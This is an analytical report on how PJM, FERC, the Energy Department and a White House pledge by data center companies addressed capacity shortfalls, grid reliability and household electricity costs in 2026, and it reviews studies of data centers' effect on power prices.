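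PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July, and its *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the details. The starting target was the 6,831 MW shortfall from the July auction. PJM would subtract any new supply that data centers or utilities had already arranged, and any demand that large loads had committed to cut. In June, it had invited data centers and developers of new plants to use a matching service to encourage private deals. A company that kept the draft's promise to pay for new generation could therefore reduce the amount PJM had to buy.

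For the remainder, developers of new plants would offer a price for a term of up to 15 years, ending in 2043. Batteries, small local generators and customers who agree to cut their use could also take part if they were new. All projects would have to be running by June 2032. PJM would choose the projects that could start earliest, then the cheapest, and the average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day.

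Each chosen plant would sell its capacity in PJM's ordinary auctions and receive a top-up if the auction price was below its offer. For example, a plant that offered $500 when the auction price was $325 would get another $175. If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at an average of $555 and the auction price stayed at $325, the top-ups would cost about $570 million a year.

PJM would require the new plants to offer their capacity in the ordinary auctions at a price of zero, which helps lower the capacity price for every buyer. But the top-up grows as that price falls. If data centers paid the top-up, households would benefit from cheaper capacity at the data centers' expense, which is close to what the draft promised. Households would lose some or all of those savings if they had to pay the top-up themselves.

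### Who would pay under the first version

PJM would divide the cost among its zones in proportion to the demand growth it expected in each between 2026 and 2028. Each zone's share would stay fixed for the whole term, even if some of the expected data centers never opened. Utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auctions would be exempt.

Within a zone, the local distribution utility would tell PJM which customers were responsible, and PJM would bill the companies that supplied them. If the utility did not, PJM would charge all customers in the zone according to their share of peak demand. PJM acknowledged that without state rules assigning the cost to data centers, it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction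 plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

A household whose state had not acted in time could therefore have paid for power plants that PJM bought because of data centers. The minimum charges in Ohio and Virginia would not have prevented this.

### FERC's objections and the amended version

FERC ruled on 29 September, the day before the bidding was due to open. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), on PJM's news site, says FERC "largely accepted" the plan but suspended it for five months to settle certain topics. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) describes a partial approval focused on concerns about how to divide the cost. Both can be right, because FERC accepted most of the design but stopped PJM from using it.

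The Energy Department then made a filing at FERC that Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) calls rare. The department wanted PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks, falls behind schedule or is canceled, so that the cost of new generation could fall on the customers responsible for it. This would help with a weakness of the first version, which fixed each zone's share in advance from a forecast.

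PJM filed an amended version on 29 October. It changed how zones share the cost, lowered the financial security that load-serving entities must post, and required them to keep paying if they leave PJM.

| | First version, 31 July | Amended version, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Starting target | 6,831 MW | The same shortfall, recalculated with newer information |
| Bidding | 30 September to 21 October 2026 | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
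| Results | By 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |
| Basis for each zone's share | Forecast growth in all demand, 2026 to 2028 | Growth in large loads, from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/29 forecast |
| Source of the growth figures | PJM's 2026 forecast | "Firm" growth that local utilities report |
| City-owned utilities and cooperatives | Some could opt out | PJM removed this option |
| Highest average price | $555 per megawatt-day | $555 per megawatt-day |

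Suppose one zone expects 900 MW of new data centers and another expects 300 MW of growth from homes and shops. The second zone would pay a quarter of the cost under the first version and nothing under the amended version. The amended version is much closer to the principle that customers should pay for the costs they cause.

The amended version does not fully solve the problem within a zone, because a zone with many new data centers also has households, and PJM still cannot put a charge on a particular data center's bill. PJM did not say in its announcement whether it kept the fallback of charging everyone. Unless states or utilities assign the cost to data centers, households near them could pay more than under the first version, because their zone's share would be larger.

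### Why the purchase may shrink to 630 MW

After utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). At the same prices as before, the top-up would fall from about $570 million a year to about $53 million.

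The smaller figure is good news for customers who might have had to pay for unneeded plants. If a data center were canceled, the whole region would have had to cover the stranded cost of its power plant, under a contract lasting up to 15 years. The smaller figure is also evidence that the July forecast included a lot of speculative demand.

No one will get a refund under the change for the July auction, which set the 2028/29 price using the earlier forecasts. Making the change before the auction might not have lowered that price. If the region had still been 630 MW short, the price would probably still have reached the cap.

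Utilities may also be reporting less growth because, under the amended plan, each megawatt of firm growth they report increases their zone's bill. Previously, they had little reason to keep forecasts low, since more expected demand could justify more construction. If they now report too little and the data centers open on time, PJM will have bought too few plants and the shortage will continue. The 630 MW is the low end of what the analysts thought possible, and PJM will not set the final target until April 2027.

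### PJM's attempt to make curtailment compulsory

PJM could also deal with a shortage by reducing demand. In January its board proposed faster connections for new loads above 50 MW that brought their own supply and strict curtailment rules for those that relied on the grid, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*.

The July version required a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. From June 2027, PJM could cut power to those without their own generation during a shortage, before it turned to its pre-emergency programs. It would pay them for this, as it pays other customers who agree to reduce demand. PJM's members had endorsed a voluntary registry, but Conboy wrote that a voluntary one would not give enough assurance of covering the shortfall, according to Aton.

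This would have gone well beyond the draft, which made curtailment optional, and the pledge, which left it out. It could also have lowered capacity costs, because PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for demand it can reliably switch off.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads in October, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). *Strike Two* (2026), an article in the gas industry trade publication Marcellus Drilling News, reported that FERC kept two small pieces of it. The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

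The jurisdictional objection is consistent with FERC's caution elsewhere, since states and utilities have traditionally decided when to cut off a retail customer. But it makes compulsory curtailment harder to achieve in PJM's region, which would need action in up to 13 states, than in Texas, which could require it with a single state law. A state that acts alone may lose data centers to its neighbors, and it must share the benefit of a lower capacity price with them.

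### The 22 July event

On 22 July 2026, the day before Trump expanded the pledge, a routine disturbance on a transmission line caused data centers using nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own generators without warning. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The switch affected voltage, frequency and power flows in Dominion's part of Virginia and across the Eastern Interconnection, the network that serves most of the eastern half of the country. PJM's operators managed the event safely but described the threat to the grid as serious.

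When a tree branch or lightning causes a fault on a power line, the voltage nearby can dip for a fraction of a second before equipment isolates the problem. A data center's protective equipment may treat the dip as the start of a blackout and switch the computers to batteries, then to generators. This makes sense for one building, but many data centers in the same area can detect the same dip and leave the grid together, suddenly cutting demand on a system that must balance supply and demand from second to second.

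When the data centers disconnect, power plants produce more electricity than customers are using. Frequency and voltage rise, and plants have to reduce their output quickly. If the swing is too large, some plants disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage and spread the disruption. Operators also have to manage the data centers' return, because 3.9 gigawatts of demand returning at once would disrupt the grid again.

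The same generators can help if operators plan their use. Suppose demand is 100,000 MW on a hot evening and only 97,000 MW of supply is available. If PJM asks data centers to move 3,900 MW to their own generators, demand on the grid falls to 96,100 MW and nobody loses power. But if the data centers disconnect without warning when supply and demand are both 100,000 MW, the grid has 3,900 MW of excess supply. The draft and the pledge both covered the use of backup generators in a shortage, but neither is known to have included a term on staying connected during a disturbance.

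### Rules for staying connected

On 16 November PJM asked FERC to approve "ride-through" requirements, which would make data centers stay connected during brief changes in voltage or frequency. They would apply to computing facilities of 50 MW or more and take effect on 16 January 2027. New data centers would have to show that they complied before they could connect and operate. Existing ones would have a year to comply, starting from the effective date or the date they began commercial operation, whichever was later.

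PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of such facilities and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. The July event therefore involved demand equal to almost two fifths of the existing total. PJM says the standards would have reduced the event's effects if data centers had been following them. But existing facilities will not have to comply until January 2028 at the earliest, so PJM could face another summer with the same risk.

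These rules would do little to lower bills directly, but companies could not have met them through a general promise to support the grid. Every data center in an area has to follow compatible technical settings, including those whose owners never signed the pledge. Howland reported that FERC had also set deadlines in July for national reliability standards for data centers.

### Using backup generators in an emergency

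Federal emergency orders allowed PJM to use backup generators without relying on voluntary cooperation. On 14 July, the Energy Department issued an order to PJM (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026), which had requested it the day before. The order let PJM work with local utilities to direct backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the most severe level of grid emergency. The department issued a similar order on 1 September.

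The orders come close to what the draft proposed for emergencies, but their legal authority comes from a federal statute. That statute also protects companies from environmental penalties for actions the orders require, which helps with air permit limits on diesel generators. The orders are a poor substitute for a permanent program because they are temporary and let PJM call on the generators at the last moment, so planners can't count on the generators when deciding how much capacity to buy.

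### Has FERC delivered faster connections?

The administration was working on faster interconnection months before the draft included an offer to support it. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Wright asked FERC to develop national standards for connecting large loads, which states had traditionally handled.

On 18 December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for data centers next to power plants inadequate and ordered changes to speed up service without shifting costs to other customers, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. PJM had also let its customers subtract an unlimited amount of on-site generation from the demand that determines their transmission charges. A 500 MW data center beside a 500 MW plant could count as zero demand, even though the grid would have to supply it if the plant failed. In June 2026, FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold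 for limiting this practice, according to the National Law Review.

FERC also approved a fast track for new power plants that June. According to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026), PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years. By mid-November it had accepted four projects. If each is the minimum size, they would add 1,000 MW, which is useful but far less than the July shortfall.

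FERC issued its main decision on Wright's request on 18 June, ordering the grid operators to justify or change their own rules rather than writing national standards itself. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the order stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

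PJM responded in November with a proposal to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). PJM says this would halve the time the process takes. A joint study could also make it less likely that a data center connects years before the plant its owner is paying for, because planners would see both projects at once and could identify the grid work each needs. But a shorter study would not speed up power plant construction or transformer delivery.

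By early December 2026, the government had delivered faster reviews for a few power plants, but the general speedup for data centers was still a proposal. The administration had given the support the draft described, and the result depended on FERC, PJM and the states.

Faster connections could also mean paying for network upgrades sooner. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not address who pays for these upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). The act that Trump signed in December gives FERC another chance to decide who pays. Proposed rules are due in early March 2027, around the time PJM hopes to open bidding for its new capacity.

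## What companies had done and what bills showed by December 2026

Most of the federal and PJM rules that would make data centers pay more had not taken effect by December 2026, so any early benefit from the pledge had to come from deals that companies made themselves. Companies made several such deals, some of them large, but the public record rarely shows whether the pledge influenced them.

### Who keeps count

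The White House web page for the pledge lists the five promises and the signatories. In late November 2026, it did not record what any signatory had built, bought or paid. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) notes that announcements by Microsoft and Anthropic likewise describe intended protections but give no before-and-after figures for household bills.

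The page gives a total of more than 300 organizations. Its list has separate entries for American Electric Power and seven of its subsidiaries, and it includes trade associations, such as the American Public Power Association, that don't serve data centers. Anthropic is still not on the list. The page also leaves out the word "adequate" when it restates the promise on grid costs, which makes that promise stricter than the one the companies signed.

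### The White House's examples

The closest thing to a compliance record is the list of seven examples in the White House release from July. Besides the NiSource deals in Indiana and Meta's in Louisiana, it gives these five:

| State | Who is involved | What the White House says | Promise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | DTE Energy, Google and Oracle | The technology companies cover their full energy and capacity costs, and customers save billions | New supply, perhaps |
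| Mississippi | Entergy and Amazon | Customers gain about $2 billion, and Amazon covers new transmission | Grid upgrades |
| Wisconsin | Alliant Energy, QTS and other developers | Developers cover all energy and infrastructure costs, and rates stay frozen for five years | New supply and grid upgrades |
| Georgia | Southern Company | Base rates stay frozen through 2029, saving a typical household over $100 a year | None directly |
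| Texas | Crusoe | A 900 MW campus runs entirely on its own gas generation and batteries | New supply |

The release gives no contract dates and gives a size in megawatts only for Crusoe. Its seven examples involve four of the companies that signed in March (Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle), but not Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI. None of the examples mentions backup power for the grid or payment for unused electricity, two of the pledge's main terms.

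Georgia is the weakest example because the release doesn't name a data center company or explain how data centers made the freeze possible. Base rates also usually exclude fuel costs, so a household's bill can rise during a freeze.

The Michigan example shows how a company can pay its full costs without adding to the power supply, which leaves the region with less spare power. The Oracle deal is probably for OpenAI's Stargate data center in Michigan, which OpenAI planned to power from the utility's existing plants and new batteries.

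Crusoe's campus avoids this problem because a data center that takes nothing from the grid can't require new transmission lines or use power that other customers need. But it also contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs, and it competes with utilities for turbines. The release does not specify how much of the 900 MW was already running.

### Deals from before the pledge

The clearest examples of new supply predate the signing on 4 March. Microsoft had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts in the Midwest and for the output of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had yet to reopen. Amazon also had a deal at the Susquehanna nuclear plant, but that plant was already running. Shotwell's offer of 1.2 gigawatts for xAI, made at the signing ceremony, was a plan for future construction.

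The best evidence on payment for unused power comes from tariffs. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* reports that the pledge largely reflects terms that 25 utilities had adopted or proposed. A company that pays a minimum charge in Ohio owes it under a tariff the state approved in July 2025, whether or not it signed the pledge.

The Energy Department's emergency orders in July and September let PJM call on data centers' backup generators without relying on the pledge. Google's promise at the signing to shift computing during extreme weather would also help, but grid operators can't tell from it how many megawatts to expect.

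Even a contract signed after March would be weak evidence that the pledge influenced the company, because companies building this many data centers have to sign contracts for power anyway. Stronger evidence would be a company accepting worse terms than it had demanded before, such as a higher minimum charge in a state that didn't require one.

### Water, noise and local opposition

The pledge dropped the draft's water and neighborhood terms, leaving each company to decide how much to do. Microsoft's reported water results cover its 2025 financial year and Google's cover 2024. Both periods ended before the draft existed, so the results cannot show a response to it. The water recycling plants that xAI promised for Memphis are a better test because the company gave a figure, 4.7 billion gallons a year, that residents can check once the plants open.

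States took up some of the dropped subjects. In June, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced standards that would make developers pay for new generation and address a range of environmental concerns, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Shapiro's administration wants to reserve the state's sales tax exemption for data centers that meet the standards. The exemption could cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so developers would have a strong reason to comply, which the pledge doesn't give them.

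The pledge did not improve public opinion of data centers in its first few months. In Heatmap Pro polls, the share of people blaming data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% by early summer 2026. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates* cites these polls but argues that data centers don't deserve the blame. The polls measure what people believe, and news coverage of data centers grew over the same period.

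### What households paid in 2026

The average US residential electricity price was 17.45 cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2026, 9.5% higher than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector* (2026). By July it was 18.31 cents, but the annual increase had slowed to 4.9%, according to preliminary federal data reported by EconoTimes.

The companies signed the pledge between those two dates, but part of the slowdown is due to the timing of an earlier jump in PJM's capacity price, in June 2025. The January comparison is between a month after the jump and a month before it, while both months in the July comparison have the higher capacity price.

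Prices also rose about as much as forecasters had expected without a pledge. In December 2025 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) predicted an average of 18.02 cents for 2026, up 4.2% from 17.29 cents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Your electric bill will probably go up in 2026*.

Regional increases varied widely around the national average. In the year to February 2026, revenue per kilowatt-hour rose 26.3% in Virginia and 21.9% in Ohio, the biggest increases in the country, according to the energy training company EUCI. Both states have many data centers, but that period ended before the signing, so the figures don't measure the pledge's effect. In May, EIA expected the steepest residential increases on the East Coast, as high as 7% a year for two years, according to Facilities Dive. Utilities there blamed fuel, the cost of protecting lines against extreme weather, and growing demand.

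Bills can also rise faster than prices when households use more electricity. The May edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) predicted that summer prices in the Pacific states would rise by 1.1%, while the average monthly summer bill there would rise by 5.6%, from $164 to $173, mostly because of higher use.

### Did data centers raise household prices or lower them?

Three new studies tried to isolate the effect of data centers on retail electricity prices. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month at about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, one study's estimate works out to a monthly bill roughly $10 lower, and the other two work out to bills roughly $3.50 and $1.70 higher.

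The estimate of a saving comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry research body. The paper starts from the problem that developers choose where to build. If they choose states where electricity is likely to stay cheap, a simple comparison will make data centers appear to keep prices down.

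Watten and colleagues get around this by using a 1947 plan for the interstate highway system. They predict each state's data center growth from the length of highway planned there, then test whether the predicted growth is associated with higher or lower prices. The highway planners didn't choose routes with data centers in mind, so this should remove the effect of developers' choices from the comparison. They find that 10% more data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, and that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6%.

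The method assumes that planned highways affect electricity prices only through data centers, after accounting for each state's population and economic output. That is debatable because highways also attract warehouses and factories, whose demand could spread the grid's fixed costs in the same way, and the method would attribute that saving to data centers. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, although a test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse the result.

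By contrast, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate from 2010 to 2024 utility data that data centers raised residential prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes. Across all customer types, prices rose by 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, less at publicly owned ones and not at all at cooperatives. The effect was larger in states with competitive generation, which fits what happened in PJM.

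*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the third estimate, from a working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine. They matched 385 data centers to the 42 utilities serving them and estimated what prices would have been without the centers added between 2020 and 2025. By their estimate, the added centers raised residential prices by 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase over the period, and industrial prices by 0.54 cents, about 15% of their increase. This does not fit well with the usual complaint that regulators protect large customers at households' expense, though the industrial customers paying more were not necessarily data centers.

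Rana and colleagues also found that colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses, raised prices, but found no discernible increase from the large technology companies' own data centers. If that holds up, the March pledge, which dropped the draft's term on leased space, covered the companies' own data centers but not the ones that raised prices. The July expansion to developers partly fixed this. The sample is small, and Nordqvist notes that Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, although the companies did not fund the research.

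These studies cover different years and utilities, and each must estimate what prices would have been without data centers. None supports the idea that data centers caused most of the national increase. According to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* (2026), the largest facilities used almost 2% of US electricity in 2024–25. That share is too small to dominate a national average. USAFacts' August review of the evidence, *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill*, concludes that data centers probably did not cause large increases in most states through 2025, though it notes some evidence of increases in some localities.

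### Who paid for the grid in 2025

A study in *Nature Energy* by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University measured cost shifts rather than prices. It covered infrastructure projects on four large grids between 2020 and 2025, and roughly 4,000 existing and planned data centers. In 2025, data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents bore most of the other $5.13 billion. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported that lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share.

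$5.13 billion is about 0.13 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over the roughly 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours that Americans buy each year, so the result is compatible with a small effect on prices. It also contradicts Janous's claim that data centers had always paid their own way, at least for the grids in the study. But linking a transmission line to data centers requires a judgment about why the utility built it, and a different judgment would change the 38% figure.

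### Wholesale prices

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas modeled the wholesale market directly. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimated what it costs to run each coal, gas and oil unit in the country. For every hour and region, their model then finds the cheapest combination of units that meets demand:

minimize the sum of (running cost × output) over all units,

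where total output equals the demand left after nuclear and renewable power, and no unit exceeds its available capacity. The price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. Running the model again without data centers gives their effect.

According to the March draft, data centers had raised average wholesale prices by 2% to 6%, and by 2028 the increase would be about 20% with moderate construction and 50% if companies built everything they proposed and used it heavily. In October, EconoTimes reported increases of 6.9% by 2025 and 12.3% by 2028 in the preferred case, probably from a later draft. Generation is a little over half the cost of electricity, so a 6% increase in wholesale prices would add at most about 3.5% to a typical bill.

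The estimates are uncertain because companies don't publish how much of their capacity they use. The model of past years also assumes the same power plants would exist with or without data centers. That is reasonable for a year or two, but over longer periods high prices encourage new plants. Watten and colleagues similarly point out that studies of short-run changes in demand leave out the new plants and power lines that lasting growth brings.

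### Testing the pledge's terms in a Texas model

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for judging the pledge's design. It places 371 announced Texas data centers, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, at their reported locations in a model of the state's grid. The model determines which power plants, batteries and lines to add, and calculates market prices and what households would pay from May to October.

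In the main case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32%. That case allows new gas plants only where gas plants already exist. If companies can also build them next to their data centers, the increase falls to 0.92 cents.

These results can be used to approximate two of the pledge's promises. Some rows assume that data centers also paid the entire transmission part of the increase. Those rows were calculated by subtracting from the published results, not by running the model again.

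| Texas case, 2023 weather | Wholesale part (cents per kWh) | Transmission part | Household increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plants at existing sites only | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| Same, but data centers pay for transmission | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| New gas plants beside data centers too | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Same, but data centers pay for transmission | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

If companies kept both promises, almost three quarters of the increase would disappear. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $4.60 more a month instead of $16.40. If companies paid only for transmission, the household would still pay $11.20 more, so the promise on new supply matters more, especially the location of the new plants. Neither the draft nor the pledge called for companies to build close to their data centers.

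The totals depend heavily on assumptions. The main result ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather is used. It rises to 1.87 cents if data centers drop out of the formula that shares transmission costs. If building plants next to data centers costs 25% more, that option becomes less attractive and the model again adds many more transmission lines.

Households may benefit less than expected from the fact that many announced data centers will never open. When Zhou and colleagues included only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part was still 0.67 cents, 60% of the full effect.

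### ICF's projection for 2030

The consultancy ICF's projection of a 15% to 40% increase by 2030 is often cited. Boak and Daly use it to show how much increased electricity demand could raise monthly bills. Klaus and MacCarthy describe it as an increase in residential rates "absent new tariff structures". They also say that rates could double at some utilities by 2050.

The projection is therefore a warning about what happens if states do nothing, and many had already acted. Neither article explains ICF's model or gives the starting year for the increase. If that year is 2026, 15% is about 3.6% a year and 40% is about 8.8%. Residential prices had risen by about 30% in the five years to October 2025, so a 15% increase would be unremarkable if it includes every cause of higher prices. If it includes only the effect of new demand, and fuel, storms and old equipment raise prices further, even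 15% would be a serious burden.

### Will bills "come down"?

In July, Trump predicted that electricity bills "will actually come down". He gave no date, so a price increase in 2026 doesn't disprove the prediction, but nothing published by December supported it for the country as a whole. PJM's auctions had already set increases that made lower bills unlikely in much of the East before 2029. Fortune (2026) reported a PJM projection that consumers' costs would rise by $6.3 billion over three years, mostly because of data centers.

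The best support for Trump's claim is the finding by Watten and colleagues that data centers made past price increases smaller than households would otherwise have faced. Actual prices still rose throughout the period of fastest data center growth. A report by the consultancy Brattle, discussed in Roberts (2026), *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, finds that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%. Most of the difference depends on choices that regulators control. A 6% cut would roughly cancel one year's increase at the 2026 pace.

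Trump's prediction also depends on companies building more power capacity than they use, which the pledge asks for only "where possible". In the Texas model, household costs rose even with new gas plants beside most of the data centers.

### Why the national price can't settle it

Too many other things affect the national average. Rhodium Group lists natural gas prices, spending on power lines, inflation, storm repairs, wildfire prevention and policy changes. A Columbia University review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, finds that prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster than inflation in 2025 for reasons that differed by region. Weather also affects the average, and EIA reported in September that the need for cooling in the summer of 2026 had been about 5% above the ten-year average.

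Much of the next few years' increase was also in progress before anyone signed. Utilities began 2026 with $14 billion of rate increases awaiting approval, according to EUCI. *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Berkeley Lab report that found regulators had approved 64% of the money utilities requested over the previous five years. If regulators approved the same share of the $14 billion, the average price would rise by about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the effect Rana and colleagues attribute to five years of new data centers.

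Construction is also slow. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) compares counties from 2010 to 2024 and finds a lag in grid construction three years after the first data centers arrive, which would be 2029 for a data center that opened just after the signing. A utility usually has to finish a project and complete a rate case before households pay for it, so 2026 bills mostly reflect decisions made years earlier.

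### What could show the pledge's effect

A better test would compare areas where signatories opened data centers under contracts made after 4 March 2026 with similar areas where companies that never signed did the same. If, for example, the price rose by 1.5 cents in the first group and 1.9 cents in the second, and prices in the two groups had been moving together before, the 0.4-cent difference would be a reasonable estimate of the pledge's effect.

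The July expansion made this harder by leaving fewer companies outside the pledge. Strict state tariffs would also hide the pledge's effect, since they apply to signatories and other companies alike. The comparison would also miss any effect on capacity prices, because a data center in one PJM area can raise the price in both areas being compared. To measure that effect, researchers would have to rerun each auction twice, once without the signatories' new data centers and once without the supply they had added, and see which changed the price more.

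Researchers could track grid costs by repeating the Cornell calculation each year for only the data centers with contracts signed after the pledge. Data centers as a whole paid 38% of these costs in 2025. If the signatories are keeping their promise, they should be paying close to 100% of the cost of new upgrades, whatever happens to the price of gas.
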